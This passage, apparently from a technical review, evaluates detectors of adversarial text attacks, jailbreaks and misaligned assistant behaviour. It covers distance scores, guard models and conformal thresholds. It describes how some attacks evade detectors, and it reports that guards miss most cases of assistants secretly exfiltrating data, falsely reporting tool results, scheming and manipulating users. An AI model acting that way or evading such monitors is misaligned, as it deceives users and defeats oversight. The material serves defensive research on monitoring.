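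Yin and colleagues describe RDE's results on the stronger attacks as worse than random guessing, which is too harsh. They compare its F1 with that of a detector that flags half of all texts. At a 10% false-alarm rate, a random detector would catch only 10% of attacks, and RDE caught at least three times as many. In their tests, RDE also caught far fewer of the original Yelp attacks than Yoo and colleagues reported (72.0% against 97.9%), so it is safer to compare figures within each paper than between papers.

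The "confidence" columns show a detector that flags a text when the classifier's highest class probability is low. On the original attacks, it did about as well as RDE or better. Chiang and Lee got an AUROC of 0.98 from confidence alone on TextFooler attacks on IMDB, but only 0.82 on TF-adj, where RDE reached 0.987 or more. Much of RDE's success against ordinary attacks may therefore come from detecting that a text is near the classifier's decision boundary, which its confidence already indicates.

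Yin and colleagues' detector, ADDMU, held up much better. It measures how far the classifier's confidence falls when random words are masked and how much its prediction varies when random parts of the network are switched off. For most tasks, this takes about 110 passes through the classifier per text.

### LAROUSSE and halfspace-mass depth

*Toward Stronger Textual Attack Detectors* (Colombo, Picot and colleagues, 2023) replaced the Gaussian with a measure of data depth. Its detector, LAROUSSE, computes the *halfspace-mass depth* of a text's last-layer vector relative to the vectors of training texts in the predicted class, and flags the text if the depth is low.

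A flat cut divides the space into two half-spaces. The halfspace-mass depth of a point is the average share of clean points on its side of a random cut. LAROUSSE estimates it with $K=10{,}000$ cuts:

$$D(h)=\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K}m_k(h),$$

where $m_k(h)$ is the share of clean texts on the same side of cut $k$ as $h$. To make each cut, LAROUSSE picks a random direction, projects 32 random clean texts onto it, and places the cut at a random point in the middle half of their range. It stores the two shares, so scoring a new text requires one projection and one comparison per cut.

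Suppose the clean points are $-2,-1,0,1$ and $2$, so that the cuts fall between $-1$ and $1$. A new point at 0 always shares its side with three of the five clean points, so its depth is 0.6. A new point at 1.5 shares its side with either two or three, and its depth is 0.5. A point at 100 is on the same side of every cut as the point at 1.5, so its depth is also 0.5. Halfspace-mass depth is therefore a poor measure of how far away an extreme point is.

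Colombo and colleagues tested LAROUSSE on STAKEOUT, a benchmark they built by adding five attacks to the four that Yoo and colleagues used. Some of the new attacks change characters instead of words. STAKEOUT uses BERT and RoBERTa classifiers for SST-2, IMDB and AG-News. The table shows averages over datasets, attacks and ten random selections of texts. "Flagged" is the share of clean texts flagged when the detector catches 90% of attacks. "Class scores" are the few numbers the classifier turns into probabilities.

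| Score | AUROC, BERT | Flagged, BERT | AUROC, RoBERTa | Flagged, RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language-model likelihood | 0.761 | 58.4% | 0.777 | 56.0% |
| Mahalanobis, last layer | 0.888 | 49.7% | 0.899 | 44.1% |
| Mahalanobis, class scores | 0.901 | 32.3% | 0.900 | 31.9% |
| LAROUSSE, last layer | 0.920 | 32.1% | 0.934 | 29.0% |

LAROUSSE was much better than Mahalanobis distance on the same layer. But most of its advantage in false alarms disappeared when Mahalanobis distance used the class scores instead. On AG-News, that version was clearly better, flagging 23.9% of clean texts compared with 39.8% for LAROUSSE. LAROUSSE did best on the other two datasets. Its results varied a lot between attacks. On BERT, it flagged 7.9% of clean texts in tests with TF-adj and 68.9% in tests with an attack that imitates typing errors.

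Colombo and colleagues present their Mahalanobis baseline as Yoo and colleagues' detector, RDE, but the baseline's formula omits kernel PCA and MCD, the two steps that distinguish RDE. The papers share some attacks and datasets, so their results can be roughly compared, although the samples differ. Averaged over IMDB, AG-News and SST-2 with BERT, RDE's AUROC was 0.941 for TextFooler, 0.924 for PWWS and 0.916 for BAE, compared with 0.933, 0.913 and 0.913 for LAROUSSE. These figures give no reason to think that LAROUSSE improves on the full version of RDE.

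### Does a missing gradient protect the detector?

An attacker can use the gradient of a detector's score to find how to move a representation so that its score falls. Mahalanobis distance has a gradient everywhere except at the mean. Halfspace-mass depth jumps when a point crosses a cut and is constant elsewhere, so its gradient is undefined at the cuts and zero everywhere else. Colombo and colleagues call this lack of a useful gradient an extra layer of security, but they did not test that claim and leave attacks on LAROUSSE to future work.

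The protection seems unlikely to last. Attacks such as TextFooler, PWWS and BAE work without gradients, by trying out words and observing the classifier's output. The stronger attacks that roughly halved RDE's detections on SST-2 did not use the gradient of RDE's score either. They worked by moving the texts further into the wrong cluster, and texts well inside a cluster have both high depth and low distance.

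It is also easy to remove a detector's gradient without making the detector safer. Rounding a Mahalanobis distance to the nearest tenth would remove the gradient, but the detector would still accept almost exactly the same texts. An attacker may need more attempts to find one of those texts without a gradient, but could still find one. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) had already warned against relying on hidden gradients.

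### Masking words instead of measuring distance

Later detectors of word substitution mostly measure how the classifier responds to small changes in the text. *RTD-Guard* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses ELECTRA, a language model trained to spot words that another model had replaced. The detector masks the five words that look most like replacements and measures the change in the classifier's confidence. A clean text usually keeps its label with about the same confidence, while an attacked text tends to return to the label it had before the attack.

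On BERT classifiers for AG-News, IMDB and Yelp, RTD-Guard had an AUROC of 0.965 to 0.989, compared with 0.944 to 0.980 for RDE. It did better in 11 of the 12 combinations of dataset and attack, and took 35 seconds to check 2,444 texts, while RDE took 64. These tests used the original four attacks, which stop once the label changes. RTD-Guard also relies on finding replaced words, which a jailbreak written from scratch doesn't contain.

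## Results on chat models, alone and beside guard models

Most available guard models were probably trained on every published kind of jailbreak, so it is hard to test them on anything new. Feng and colleagues therefore trained their own guards on deliberately narrow data. Their benchmark, Misalignment Out Of Distribution (MOOD), measures how well these guards detect seven kinds of failure absent from their training data, and how much a distance score adds.

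The training data are 85,164 conversations. Feng and colleagues took the prompts from hh-rlhf, had a language model answer them with varying degrees of harmful intent, and sorted the results into safe and unsafe with the help of a second model. The unseen failures are:

- jailbreaks, such as harmful requests in a simple cipher;
- false reports about tools, for example saying that a playlist exists after the tool returned an error;
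- hidden tool use, such as secretly emailing the user's data to someone;
- insecure code;
- scheming, where the assistant's written reasoning reveals a hidden goal;
- extreme flattery;
- "controlling" replies, which nudge users towards harming themselves.

Only the jailbreaks are attacks by the user. In the other six, the problem is the assistant's behavior, so the detectors score the whole conversation, not just the prompt.

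A language model also searched the guard's training conversations for each kind of failure. It flagged controlling replies in 7.8% of them and every other kind in less than 3%. Feng and colleagues attribute most of these matches to errors by the searching model. But the guard detected 82.7% of controlling replies, far more than of any other unseen kind, so its training data may have included some.

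### Adding a distance to the guard's score

The distance score uses the guard's own hidden states, taken at the last token of the last layer. Feng and colleagues fitted one Gaussian to these vectors for the safe training conversations and added the Mahalanobis distance $D$ to the guard's score:

$$S(x)=S_{\text{guard}}(x)+\lambda D(x).$$

The distances typically ranged from 50 to 100, while the guard's scores were much smaller, so $\lambda$ has to bring the two onto a similar scale. Feng and colleagues chose the largest $\lambda$ that did not reduce recall at 1% FPR on the familiar kind of unsafe conversation, without using the unseen failures.

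This rule differs from flagging a conversation whenever either score is high. Suppose $\lambda=0.1$ and the threshold is 5. A conversation with a guard score of $-1$ and a distance of 70 has a combined score of 6, so the detector flags it even though neither score is extreme. A conversation with a guard score of $-6$ and a distance of 90 has a combined score of 3 and passes, because the low guard score offsets the large distance.

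The table shows recall at 1% FPR with guards built on Gemma 2 9B, an open model from Google. The perplexity score is the average negative log probability per token under a language model fine-tuned on the safe conversations.

| Kind of failure | Guard alone | With Mahalanobis | With perplexity | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar unsafe conversations | 90.8% | 91.3% | 91.1% | 91.1% |
| Jailbreaks | 46.3% | 64.7% | 61.1% | 70.0% |
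| False reports about tools | 0.6% | 2.7% | 0.1% | 0.7% |
| Hidden tool use | 2.8% | 8.5% | 0.1% | 2.2% |
| Insecure code | 0.0% | 1.8% | 0.1% | 0.6% |
| Scheming | 37.1% | 47.7% | 45.7% | 51.4% |
| Extreme flattery | 49.9% | 53.8% | 58.6% | 59.9% |
| Controlling replies | 82.7% | 87.8% | 88.1% | 89.7% |
| Average of the seven unseen kinds | 31.3% | 38.1% | 36.3% | 39.2% |

Feng and colleagues report averages of 38.8% for the guard alone and 44.8% with Mahalanobis distance added, but those figures include the familiar conversations in the first row. The gain is between 6 and 7 points with or without that row. Detection improved most for jailbreaks, while every combination missed almost all deceptive tool use and insecure code.

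Perplexity worked well on flattery, where many of the words are unusual. In a false report about a tool, only a few tokens are out of place, and averaging over the whole conversation dilutes their effect.

The benefit of the distance also depends on how many false alarms the operator accepts. At 0.5% FPR it raised the published average only from 33.7% to 34.9%, but at 2% FPR it raised it from 44.1% to 56.3%. (The same comparison gives 43.1% at 1% FPR where the main results have 44.8%, so the exact size of the gain is uncertain.)

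Nearly all of the gain came from using the guard's last token as the representation. Feng and colleagues compared six options, taking the last token, the average over tokens or the largest value in each dimension from either the original Gemma model or the trained guard. The guard's last token gave the 38.1% in the table, while the other five gave between 31.9% and 33.4%, hardly better than using no distance. They explain that the guard's training acts directly on its last token, which makes that vector richer in information about safety. But they compared the six options on the same unseen failures used for the reported results, so the reported gain is probably a little too high.

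### The safe–unsafe axis

Feng and colleagues plotted the main directions of variation in the hidden states of a larger guard model, built on Qwen2.5-32B, to understand why the distance helped more with some failures than others. The familiar conversations lay mostly along a single line, which they call the safe–unsafe axis. Flattery and controlling replies also fell along this axis, and the distance raised recall on them by a small proportion. It raised recall by a much larger proportion on tool deception and insecure code, which lay far from the axis.

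This account holds only for relative gains. Recall on insecure code rose from 0% to 3.2%, an infinite relative increase, but the detector still misses 96.8% of these cases. Adding the distance raised recall by 22.2 percentage points for jailbreaks and 18.6 for scheming, but by only 3.0 for false reports about tools and 0.4 for hidden tool use. The detector therefore still misses almost all of the conversations that look most unusual in the plot.

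Feng and colleagues note that a model can lose distinctions that its training doesn't require, as RoBERTa did with text length when it learned to classify film reviews. The weighted sum may be another cause. They say the guard learned from its training data that function calls are safe, and a confident "safe" can cancel a large distance. Results for the distance alone would help separate these explanations, but they report the distance only in combination with the guard.

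### A larger guard or more varied training

Feng and colleagues found that Mahalanobis distance raised average recall on the unseen failures for all six base models they tried, with gains from 3.0 points on Gemma 2 27B to 8.6 points on Qwen2.5-32B. An ensemble of five guards did not help, because their outputs were nearly the same.

The paper claims that adding OOD detection to a small guard improves recall more than making the guard 20 times larger, but this is true of only one comparison. The guard built on Qwen2.5-1.5B, with both Mahalanobis distance and perplexity, caught an average of 29.9% of unseen failures, while the 32B guard alone caught 28.5%. With Mahalanobis distance only, the small guard caught 26.9%, less than the large one. The claim also fails for Gemma, where the 2B guard with both additions caught 27.4% and the 27B guard alone caught 32.9%. The perplexity score requires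 running a second fine-tuned model, but two small models still take much less compute to run than one with 32 billion parameters.

Training on more varied data improved recall more than adding the distance did. Feng and colleagues trained more guards on the original data plus six of the seven failures, and tested each guard on the failure left out. With Gemma 2 9B, average recall on the left-out failure was 51.8%, compared with 38.1% for the narrowly trained guard with Mahalanobis distance. Part of this improvement comes from similarities between the test sets, since a guard trained on one kind of tool deception detects the other kind better.

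Feng and colleagues tried to correct for those similarities by training six guards on one extra failure each and counting a conversation as caught if any of the six flagged it. Together these guards caught 47.0%, so they conclude that variety itself helps with only some failures. However, each guard is allowed to flag 1% of safe conversations, so the six together could flag up to 6%. The single guard with varied training caught more with a lower limit on false alarms, which makes variety look more valuable than they conclude. They did not add the distance to this single guard, so it is unclear how much the distance would help a commercial guard trained on many kinds of failure.

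### Harmless conversations in Swahili

Adding Mahalanobis distance made the guard flag 98.4% of the harmless Swahili conversations, while adding perplexity made it flag only 10.9%. When Feng and colleagues included 20 harmless Swahili conversations in the data used to fit the Gaussian, the false-alarm rate with Mahalanobis distance fell to 7.6%.

It may seem odd that 20 examples can matter among tens of thousands. They barely move the mean, but they add variance in a direction where there was almost none. Suppose that $m$ new conversations join a reference set of $N$, all displaced from the mean by the same vector $v$. If $m$ is much smaller than $N$, the covariance grows by about $\frac{m}{N}vv^\top$, and the squared distance $D_v^2$ due to this displacement shrinks to

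$$\frac{D_v^2}{1+\frac{m}{N}D_v^2}.$$

For example, suppose $N$ is 60,000, ordinary conversations have a distance of 60, and Swahili adds 6,000 to the squared distance. With no Swahili examples in the reference set, a Swahili conversation has a distance of $\sqrt{3{,}600+6{,}000}\approx98$. With 20 examples, the 6,000 shrinks to 2,000 and the distance to 75. With 100 examples, the distance is 64, close to that of an ordinary conversation.

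The same arithmetic also makes harmful conversations in Swahili less unusual. Average recall stayed at 44.8% after the change, but MOOD has no set of unsafe Swahili conversations, so that figure does not show whether the detector would still catch them.

The remedy also requires someone to notice that the detector is flagging Swahili, and someone who reads Swahili to confirm that the examples are harmless. The operator must then repeat this for the next language, file format or specialist subject. Even with the remedy, the detector flagged Swahili conversations at more than seven times the intended rate.

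### Hidden-state detectors on the same prompts

MOOD tests one kind of distance, while *SALLIE* (Azov, Rivlin and Shtar, 2026) compares its own detector with earlier ones on the same jailbreaks and prompt injections, delivered as text or images. SALLIE stores the last-token hidden states of about 45,000 harmless and 20,000 malicious inputs. At each of several adjacent layers, it finds the $k$ stored inputs most similar to a new one and computes the share that are malicious. The score is the average of these shares. With two layers and $k = 5$, for example, four malicious neighbours at one layer and two at the other give a score of 0.6.

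SALLIE classifies an input by counting votes among the nearest stored examples, regardless of how far away they are. An input unlike any stored example therefore still gets its label from the closest ones.

Azov and colleagues also re-ran Hua and colleagues' margin-based detector, Representational Contrastive Scoring, in its nearest-neighbour version on the same three small vision-language models as SALLIE. They used validation data to set the thresholds for the detectors in the table so that each flagged at most 0.1% of harmless inputs. The two language-model judges were the exception, as they gave a verdict without a threshold. Balanced accuracy averages the share of attacks caught and the share of harmless inputs passed, so 0.5 is chance.

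| Detector | Model | Text jailbreaks missed | Text injections missed | Harmless text flagged | Balanced accuracy, text and images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EEG-Defender | Vicuna-7B | 82% | 62% | 77% | 0.45 |
| PIShield | Qwen2.5-7B | 3% | 0% | 100% | 0.45 |
| HiddenDetect | LLaVA-7B | 17% | 70% | 2% | 0.65 |
| Contrastive scoring | SmolVLM2 | 96% | 89% | 7% | 0.54 |
| Contrastive scoring | Gemma-3-4B | 31% | 31% | 4% | 0.80 |
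| Contrastive scoring | Phi-3.5 | 17% | 0% | 32% | 0.87 |
| SALLIE | SmolVLM2 | 30% | 76% | 0.2% | 0.68 |
| SALLIE | Gemma-3-4B | 20% | 25% | 6% | 0.85 |
| SALLIE | Phi-3.5 | 39% | 32% | 0.5% | 0.88 |
| Judge | Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite | 4% | 8% | 0% | 0.85 |
| Judge | GPT-4.1-Mini | 7% | 1% | 0% | 0.94 |

The first two rows are weak evidence against PIShield and EEG-Defender. Azov and colleagues fitted PIShield, a probe, to the same validation data they used to set its threshold. EEG-Defender compares a prompt's distances to a harmless and a malicious average, and the team computed both averages from those data. The validation data contained no text injections, whereas SALLIE and contrastive scoring had 10,000 stored text injections from the same collection as the test. Almost all the harmless validation texts were exam questions, while the harmless test texts came from other kinds of task.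 PIShield flagged every harmless test text, so its balanced accuracy mainly reflects a badly placed threshold rather than how well its scores rank prompts.

Comparing SALLIE with contrastive scoring is fairer, because both used the same models and stored examples. On Phi-3.5, their balanced accuracy was almost equal. Contrastive scoring caught more text attacks but flagged 32% of harmless texts, compared with 0.5% for SALLIE, which missed about a third of the text attacks. Azov and colleagues do not claim that the small difference in balanced accuracy is statistically significant.

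The re-run also confirmed that the learned projection in contrastive scoring is unstable. On Gemma-3 with text, the method's F1 was 0.939 and 0.954 with two random seeds and 0.322 with a third. Hua and colleagues had seen their false-alarm rate vary between runs while the AUROC hardly changed. Azov and colleagues don't report AUROC, so it is unclear whether the third seed produced a bad projection or only a bad threshold.

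SALLIE has no random training step, but its results depended heavily on the chat model. Of the 140 images in one set of injections, it caught none on Gemma-3 and all on Phi-3.5.

On text, both language-model judges clearly beat every hidden-state detector in the table, and both are small by 2025 standards. They did worse on images, where Gemini missed 75% of injections. A judge adds another model call for every prompt, while SALLIE has to store 3.3 to 10.7 gigabytes of vectors per chat model and took 43 to 420 milliseconds to search them on text.

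### Measuring the answer as well

*PROOD* (Tint, 2025) describes a detector for out-of-distribution prompts that uses both the prompt and the beginning of the chat model's answer. The answer can resolve an ambiguity in the prompt, such as whether a question about killing a child concerns a person or a computer process.

To set up PROOD, the operator supplies a label such as "harmful or illegal", and Llama 3 writes 200 prompts that fit the label and 200 that don't. The detector joins the embeddings of each prompt and its answer into one vector, fits a Gaussian to each group, and scores a new pair by its likelihood ratio under the two Gaussians. The score contrasts the two groups using squared Mahalanobis distances, so it doesn't measure distance from normal use, despite PROOD's name.

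With so few examples, a full covariance matrix is hopeless, and the version that used one had an F1 of zero. PROOD keeps the variance of every dimension and, for each dimension $i$, the covariance $c_i$ between its value $p_i$ in the prompt and $r_i$ in the answer. The squared distance then splits into many two-dimensional ones:

$$D^2=\sum_i \begin{pmatrix}p_i-\mu_i\\ r_i-\nu_i\end{pmatrix}^{\!\top}\begin{pmatrix}\sigma_i^2 & c_i\\ c_i & \tau_i^2\end{pmatrix}^{-1}\begin{pmatrix}p_i-\mu_i\\ r_i-\nu_i\end{pmatrix}.$$

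Here $\mu_i$ and $\nu_i$ are the means and $\sigma_i^2$ and $\tau_i^2$ the variances.

PROOD separated AdvBench prompts from ordinary instructions in the Self-Instruct collection with an AUROC of 0.979, compared with 0.801 for a cosine distance. With the label "impossible to answer", it separated questions that need a live tool, such as one about today's weather, from ordinary instructions with an AUROC of 0.991. Those questions are harmless but likely to make the model fail, so the same method can detect a different property when given a suitable label.

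Tint gives the cosine-distance detector an FPR@95 of 9.7% on AdvBench, which is inconsistent with the reported AUROC of 0.801. A detector that catches 95% of harmful prompts while flagging 9.7% of clean ones must have an AUROC of at least $0.95\times0.903\approx0.86$. PROOD's figures are consistent with each other. But AdvBench and Self-Instruct also differ in style, and the paper doesn't report the same Gaussian score on prompts alone, which would show how much the answers contribute.

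### Why the results cannot be ranked

The table collects headline results from several studies. MTK and T3 both score a prompt by its nearest neighbours.

| Study | Representation | Clean test data | Harmful test data | Metric | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feng and colleagues | Guard's last layer, plus guard score | Safe answers to hh-rlhf prompts | Seven unseen failures | Recall at 1% FPR | 38.1% |
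| Tehabsim and colleagues, MTK | Several layers of Llama-2 | Real chatbot messages | Twelve jailbreak families | Recall at 1% FPR | 12.5% |
| Azov and colleagues | Several layers of Phi-3.5 | Text tasks, image questions | Jailbreaks and injections | Balanced accuracy | 0.88 |
| Hua and colleagues | Projected layer of LLaVA | Image questions, harmless texts | Mostly unseen attack sets | AUROC | 0.986 |
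| Tint | Prompt and answer embeddings | Self-Instruct | AdvBench | AUROC | 0.979 |
| Ganguly and colleagues, T3 | Three embedding models | General instructions | XSTest | AUROC | 0.58–0.68 |
| Ganguly and colleagues, T3 | Three embedding models | General instructions | Breaches of workplace rules | AUROC | 0.997–0.998 |

These results can all be correct, because each depends on the test as well as the detector. The last two rows use the same detector and clean data, and differ only in the harmful prompts. Changing the clean data and the method can matter as much. On AdvBench, a plain Mahalanobis distance scored 0.27 in Ganguly and colleagues' tests, while PROOD scored 0.979 with different clean prompts, synthetic harmful examples and access to the answer.

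The ranking of two detectors on the same prompts can depend on the metric. On Llama-2, Tehabsim and colleagues compared MTK with a simple measure of how improbable the text is. MTK had an average AUROC of 0.935, compared with 0.574 for the simple measure. But with thresholds set for 1% false positives, the simple measure caught 17.1% of attacks and MTK caught 12.5%, because the simple measure detected a few attacks with strange suffixes very well and was nearly useless on the rest.

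The chat model matters as well. In the same study, HiddenDetect had an average AUROC of 0.930 on Vicuna and 0.591 on Llama-3.

The choice of reference examples can determine whether a detector catches an attack. Tehabsim and colleagues redrew MTK's stored examples at random, changing nothing else. On Mistral, detection of one family of suffix attacks ranged from 0% to 100% across draws. They then replaced 200 of the 800 malicious examples with prompts in the style of those attacks. With false positives limited to 5%, detection of the family on Llama-3 rose from 0.2% to 100%, while average detection of the other eleven families fell from 78.5% to 72.7%. On Mistral, the same change reduced detection of the suffix attacks from 43.8% to 32.4% and average detection of the others from 47.2% to 9.5%.

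MTK's published settings include a random seed for each chat model. When Tehabsim and colleagues repeated the experiment with about 50 seeds, the published seed had the highest average AUROC on three of the four models and the second highest on the fourth.

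## False alarms and thresholds that do not transfer

A distance of 67 means nothing until the operator knows what clean prompts score. Operators therefore set thresholds by ranking a new prompt among clean ones. Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, study a simple way of doing this, the *conformal p-value*. Take $n$ clean calibration prompts with scores $s_1,\dots,s_n$, where higher scores are more suspicious. The p-value of a new prompt $x$ is

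$$p(x)=\frac{1+\#\{i:\,s_i\ge s(x)\}}{n+1}.$$

Suppose there are 999 calibration prompts, and four of them score at least as high as the new one. Then $p=(1+4)/(999+1)=5/1000$, where the added 1s count the new prompt itself. An operator who flags every prompt with $p\le0.01$ would flag this one. That rule flags any prompt that scores above the 990th of the 999 calibration scores, sorted in increasing order, so the threshold is nearly the same as the plain 99% quantile.

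A clean prompt gets a p-value of $t$ or less with probability at most $t$, provided that it and the calibration prompts are independent draws from the same distribution. The new prompt is then equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the ranking, and ten of those places give $p\le0.01$. This guarantee doesn't require the scores to be Gaussian or to distinguish attacks from clean prompts. A useless score also flags 1% of clean prompts, but it catches hardly any attacks.

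The guarantee holds on average over possible calibration sets, so the false-alarm rate with any one set may exceed the target. With 999 calibration prompts and a target of 1%, the actual rate has a standard deviation of about 0.3 percentage points. With 200 prompts and a target of 5%, it is about 1.5 points. Bates and colleagues also construct more conservative p-values whose guarantee holds for a chosen share of calibration sets, but using them lowers the detection rate somewhat.

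Calibration prompts must also stay out of the reference set. Otherwise, a nearest-neighbour detector with $k=1$ would measure each one's distance to its own stored copy, which is zero, and the threshold would be far too low.

Attacks left in the calibration set usually make a detector flag fewer prompts. If ten jailbreaks among the 999 calibration prompts score higher than everything else, any prompt that scores below them has a p-value of at least 11/1000, so a detector set to 1% will not flag it. *Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data* (2025) reports that such contamination often pushes the false-alarm rate well below its target and can greatly reduce detection. The false-alarm rate can exceed the target when the leftover attacks score lower than clean prompts, as harmful requests often did under the plain distances in Ganguly and colleagues' tests.

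### What an alarm is worth when attacks are rare

The chance that a prompt is clean depends on how common attacks are as well as on the prompt's p-value, so a p-value of 0.005 doesn't mean a 0.5% chance. Suppose 100 of 100,000 prompts are harmful, and a detector has 65% recall at 1% FPR. It catches 65 harmful prompts and raises 999 false alarms, so only 65 of the 1,064 flagged prompts, about 6%, are harmful.

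If $\pi$ is the share of prompts that are harmful, the share of flags that are right is

$$\text{precision}=\frac{\pi\cdot\text{recall}}{\pi\cdot\text{recall}+(1-\pi)\cdot\text{FPR}}.$$

The same detector looks very different on other mixtures:

| Harmful share of prompts | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|
| 50% | 98% |
| 8% | 85% |
| 2% | 57% |
| 0.1% | 6% |

Many benchmarks are close to the first row. *PreAct-Bench* (2026), which tests whether language models can predict unethical behaviour from partial records of actions, uses the 8% in the second row as its realistic rate. Nobody knows the actual rate for a given chat service in advance, and it can change from week to week.

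Better recall hardly helps in the last row. Even if a detector caught all 100 harmful prompts at 1% FPR, only 9% of its flags would be correct. For half of the flags to be correct at 65% recall, the FPR would have to fall to 0.065%, or 65 false alarms in 99,900 clean prompts. Setting a conformal threshold for that rate takes more than 1,500 calibration prompts, because the smallest possible p-value with $n$ calibration prompts is $1/(n+1)$. Showing with 95% confidence that the FPR is that low takes about 4,600 fresh clean prompts without a single false alarm. Most of the tests described so far used too few clean prompts to measure such a rate.

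Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, found the same problem in detectors that read records of an AI agent's actions. Eleven published evaluations used test sets in which 16% to 86% of the samples were attacks or anomalies, and none varied that share. One of their own detectors, with an AUROC of 0.879, raised 12.2 false alerts for every true one at an attack rate of 2%. Its precision ranged from 3.9% to 11.7% depending on how many of the harmless sessions were hard to classify, with the attack rate unchanged.

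### Blocking, reviewing and checking again

At 6% precision, automatic blocking would refuse about 15 harmless prompts for every harmful one it stopped. That might be acceptable on a service where a wrong refusal does little harm and a single successful attack would be disastrous. On a general chat service, it would mostly annoy people who ask unusual questions, often the same people repeatedly.

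False alarms do less harm when flagged prompts go to human reviewers than when they trigger automatic action. At a minute each, 1,064 flagged prompts take nearly 18 hours to read, and reviewers find 65 harmful prompts without having to search all 100,000. Review may come too late to prevent an answer, and the work grows with traffic. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026), a paper on agents that wrongly report success, describes a detector with 50% precision as suitable for choosing cases to review but not for acting alone. A detector with 6% precision is much less suited to automatic action.

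The best use of such an alarm is probably to trigger a slower, more accurate check, as TrajGuard does with its language-model judge. Suppose the second check catches 90% of harmful prompts and flags 2% of clean ones. Of the 1,064 prompts already flagged, it would flag about 58 harmful ones and 20 clean ones, so about three quarters of its flags would be correct. But the clean prompts that reach the second check are unusual, so it may flag more of them. If it flags 20%, about 200 false alarms remain and precision falls below a quarter. An operator should therefore measure the second check on clean prompts that the distance score has already flagged.

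Different safeguards tend to raise false alarms on the same harmless prompts. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* tested seven safeguards around the chat model Vicuna, using 100 benign prompts built to match harmful ones. At least one safeguard led to a refusal on 60 of the prompts. If the safeguards' errors had been independent, that number would have been 81.

The same experiment shows that false alarms increase when every safeguard can block a prompt by itself. Vicuna refused 8% of these prompts with no safeguard and between 8% and 39% when the safeguards were tested one at a time. The assembled system refused 83%, including 23 prompts that Vicuna had not refused with any single safeguard. Two of the safeguards change how the model generates its answer, so their effects can combine in ways that separate tests don't reveal.

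### When clean traffic changes

The conformal guarantee does not cover clean prompts unlike those in the calibration set. If a tenth of the clean traffic is of a new kind and the detector flags all of it, the false-alarm rate rises from the nominal 1% to 10.9%.

*How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* measured such a failure on two probes whose thresholds were meant to block 1% of 805 general instructions. The table shows what they actually blocked.

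| Clean prompts | Middle-layer probe | Early-layer probe |
|---|---|---|
| Calibration instructions | 1.8% | 1.3% |
| Benign half of JailbreakBench | 26% | 7% |
| OR-Bench, harmless but alarming requests | 15% | 1% |

The middle-layer probe separated the harmful half of JailbreakBench from the benign half with an AUROC of 0.933, but it still blocked a quarter of the benign half. The early-layer probe had fewer false alarms, but it separated two harmless collections from each other better than it separated harmful prompts from benign ones. The middle-layer probe also separated the two harmless collections fairly well, with an AUROC of 0.792.

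A test by Tehabsim and colleagues is more relevant to distance scores because it included MTK, which ranks a prompt's neighbours. They used 200 prompts from Dolly, a collection of instructions written by a company's employees, to set each threshold to flag 5% of clean prompts. They then applied the thresholds to harmless messages from real users in ToxicChat.

| Detector | Llama-2 | Llama-3 | Mistral | Vicuna |
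|---|---|---|---|---|
| MTK | 23.6% | 11.6% | 27.2% | 25.2% |
| Linear probe | 19.8% | 12.4% | 16.6% | 16.4% |
| Improbability of the text | 16.2% | 12.2% | 13.8% | 17.4% |
| HiddenDetect | 7.8% | 6.8% | 2.6% | 9.8% |

With only 200 calibration prompts, chance alone could produce a measured false-alarm rate of up to about 9%. Most of these rates are well above that. Calibrating MTK on equally few ToxicChat prompts gave fewer false alarms, so the kind of prompt mattered as well as the number. Dolly had also supplied part of the reference or training data for MTK and the probe, so new Dolly prompts scored unusually low and pulled the threshold down.

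A threshold that is too low also makes detection look better than it is. On Llama-2, MTK caught an average of 96.5% of attacks with the Dolly threshold, but only 57.0% with a threshold set on real users' messages. An evaluator who calibrated on tidy instructions and never checked the false-alarm rate on anything else would report the 96.5%.

Thresholds transferred better, though not exactly, between ToxicChat and WildChat, which are both collections of real conversations. An operator's own recent traffic, with attacks removed, is therefore the obvious source of calibration prompts.

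*A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) describes several fixes for cases where the change is partly known. One is to set a separate threshold for each group of prompts, such as each language. With a single threshold, a detector could flag 20% of Swahili prompts and no others, yet still have an overall false-alarm rate of 1% if Swahili made up 5% of the traffic.

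The operator can also reweight the calibration scores to match the current mix of prompts. Suppose code makes up 10% of the calibration set but half of the traffic. Each code prompt then gets a weight of 5 and every other prompt a weight of 5/9, and the operator sets the threshold at the chosen quantile of the weighted scores. This makes the threshold less precise, because 1,000 scores with these weights give about as much information as 360 equally weighted ones. If traffic changes gradually, the operator can give recent prompts more weight.

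None of these repairs works for a kind of prompt that is missing from the calibration set, because there are no scores from such prompts to reweight or to compute a group threshold from. Swahili conversations were missing from the calibration set of Feng and colleagues' detector, which flagged nearly all of them.

Recalibration also can't catch attacks that score low. *Confidently Wrong* (Biswas, 2026) set thresholds for three text classifiers at the 99th percentile of scores on one benign collection, then tested them on other kinds of prompt injection and jailbreak. The share of attacks missed ranged from 1% to 97%. The classifiers gave the missed attacks an average attack probability of 1% or less, so a slightly lower threshold would probably not have caught many of them.

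### From probes to distance scores

Much of the evidence on poor transfer comes from probes. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained probes on the last-token hidden states of seven chat models to distinguish ordinary instructions from harmful questions, which came from one of two collections. Accuracy was above 98% on further prompts from the same collections, but they report that it fell by 15 to 99 percentage points on other collections.

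Those losses came mostly from harmful prompts that the probes missed. Accuracy fell by 56 to 99 points on two unfamiliar harmful collections, HarmBench and AdvBench, but by only 4 to 21 points on Dolly, which is harmless. (The low end of the reported range doesn't match these figures.) The drop on Dolly is still serious, because the probes flagged 5% to 21% of plain instructions.

Wang and colleagues then tested what the probes had learned by having a language model replace the dangerous words in harmful prompts but keep the structure, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". The probes still classified 63% to 92% of these harmless prompts as malicious. Rewording the prompts in a different style removed most of the false alarms. The probes also flagged 40% to 80% of the safe questions in XSTest, which contain words such as "kill". The probes had apparently learned the typical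 phrasing and vocabulary of harmful datasets.

A one-class distance score can't make that mistake, because it is fitted without harmful examples. For the same reason, a new collection of attacks puts it at no special disadvantage. It can still miss attacks, but only those that lie close to clean prompts.

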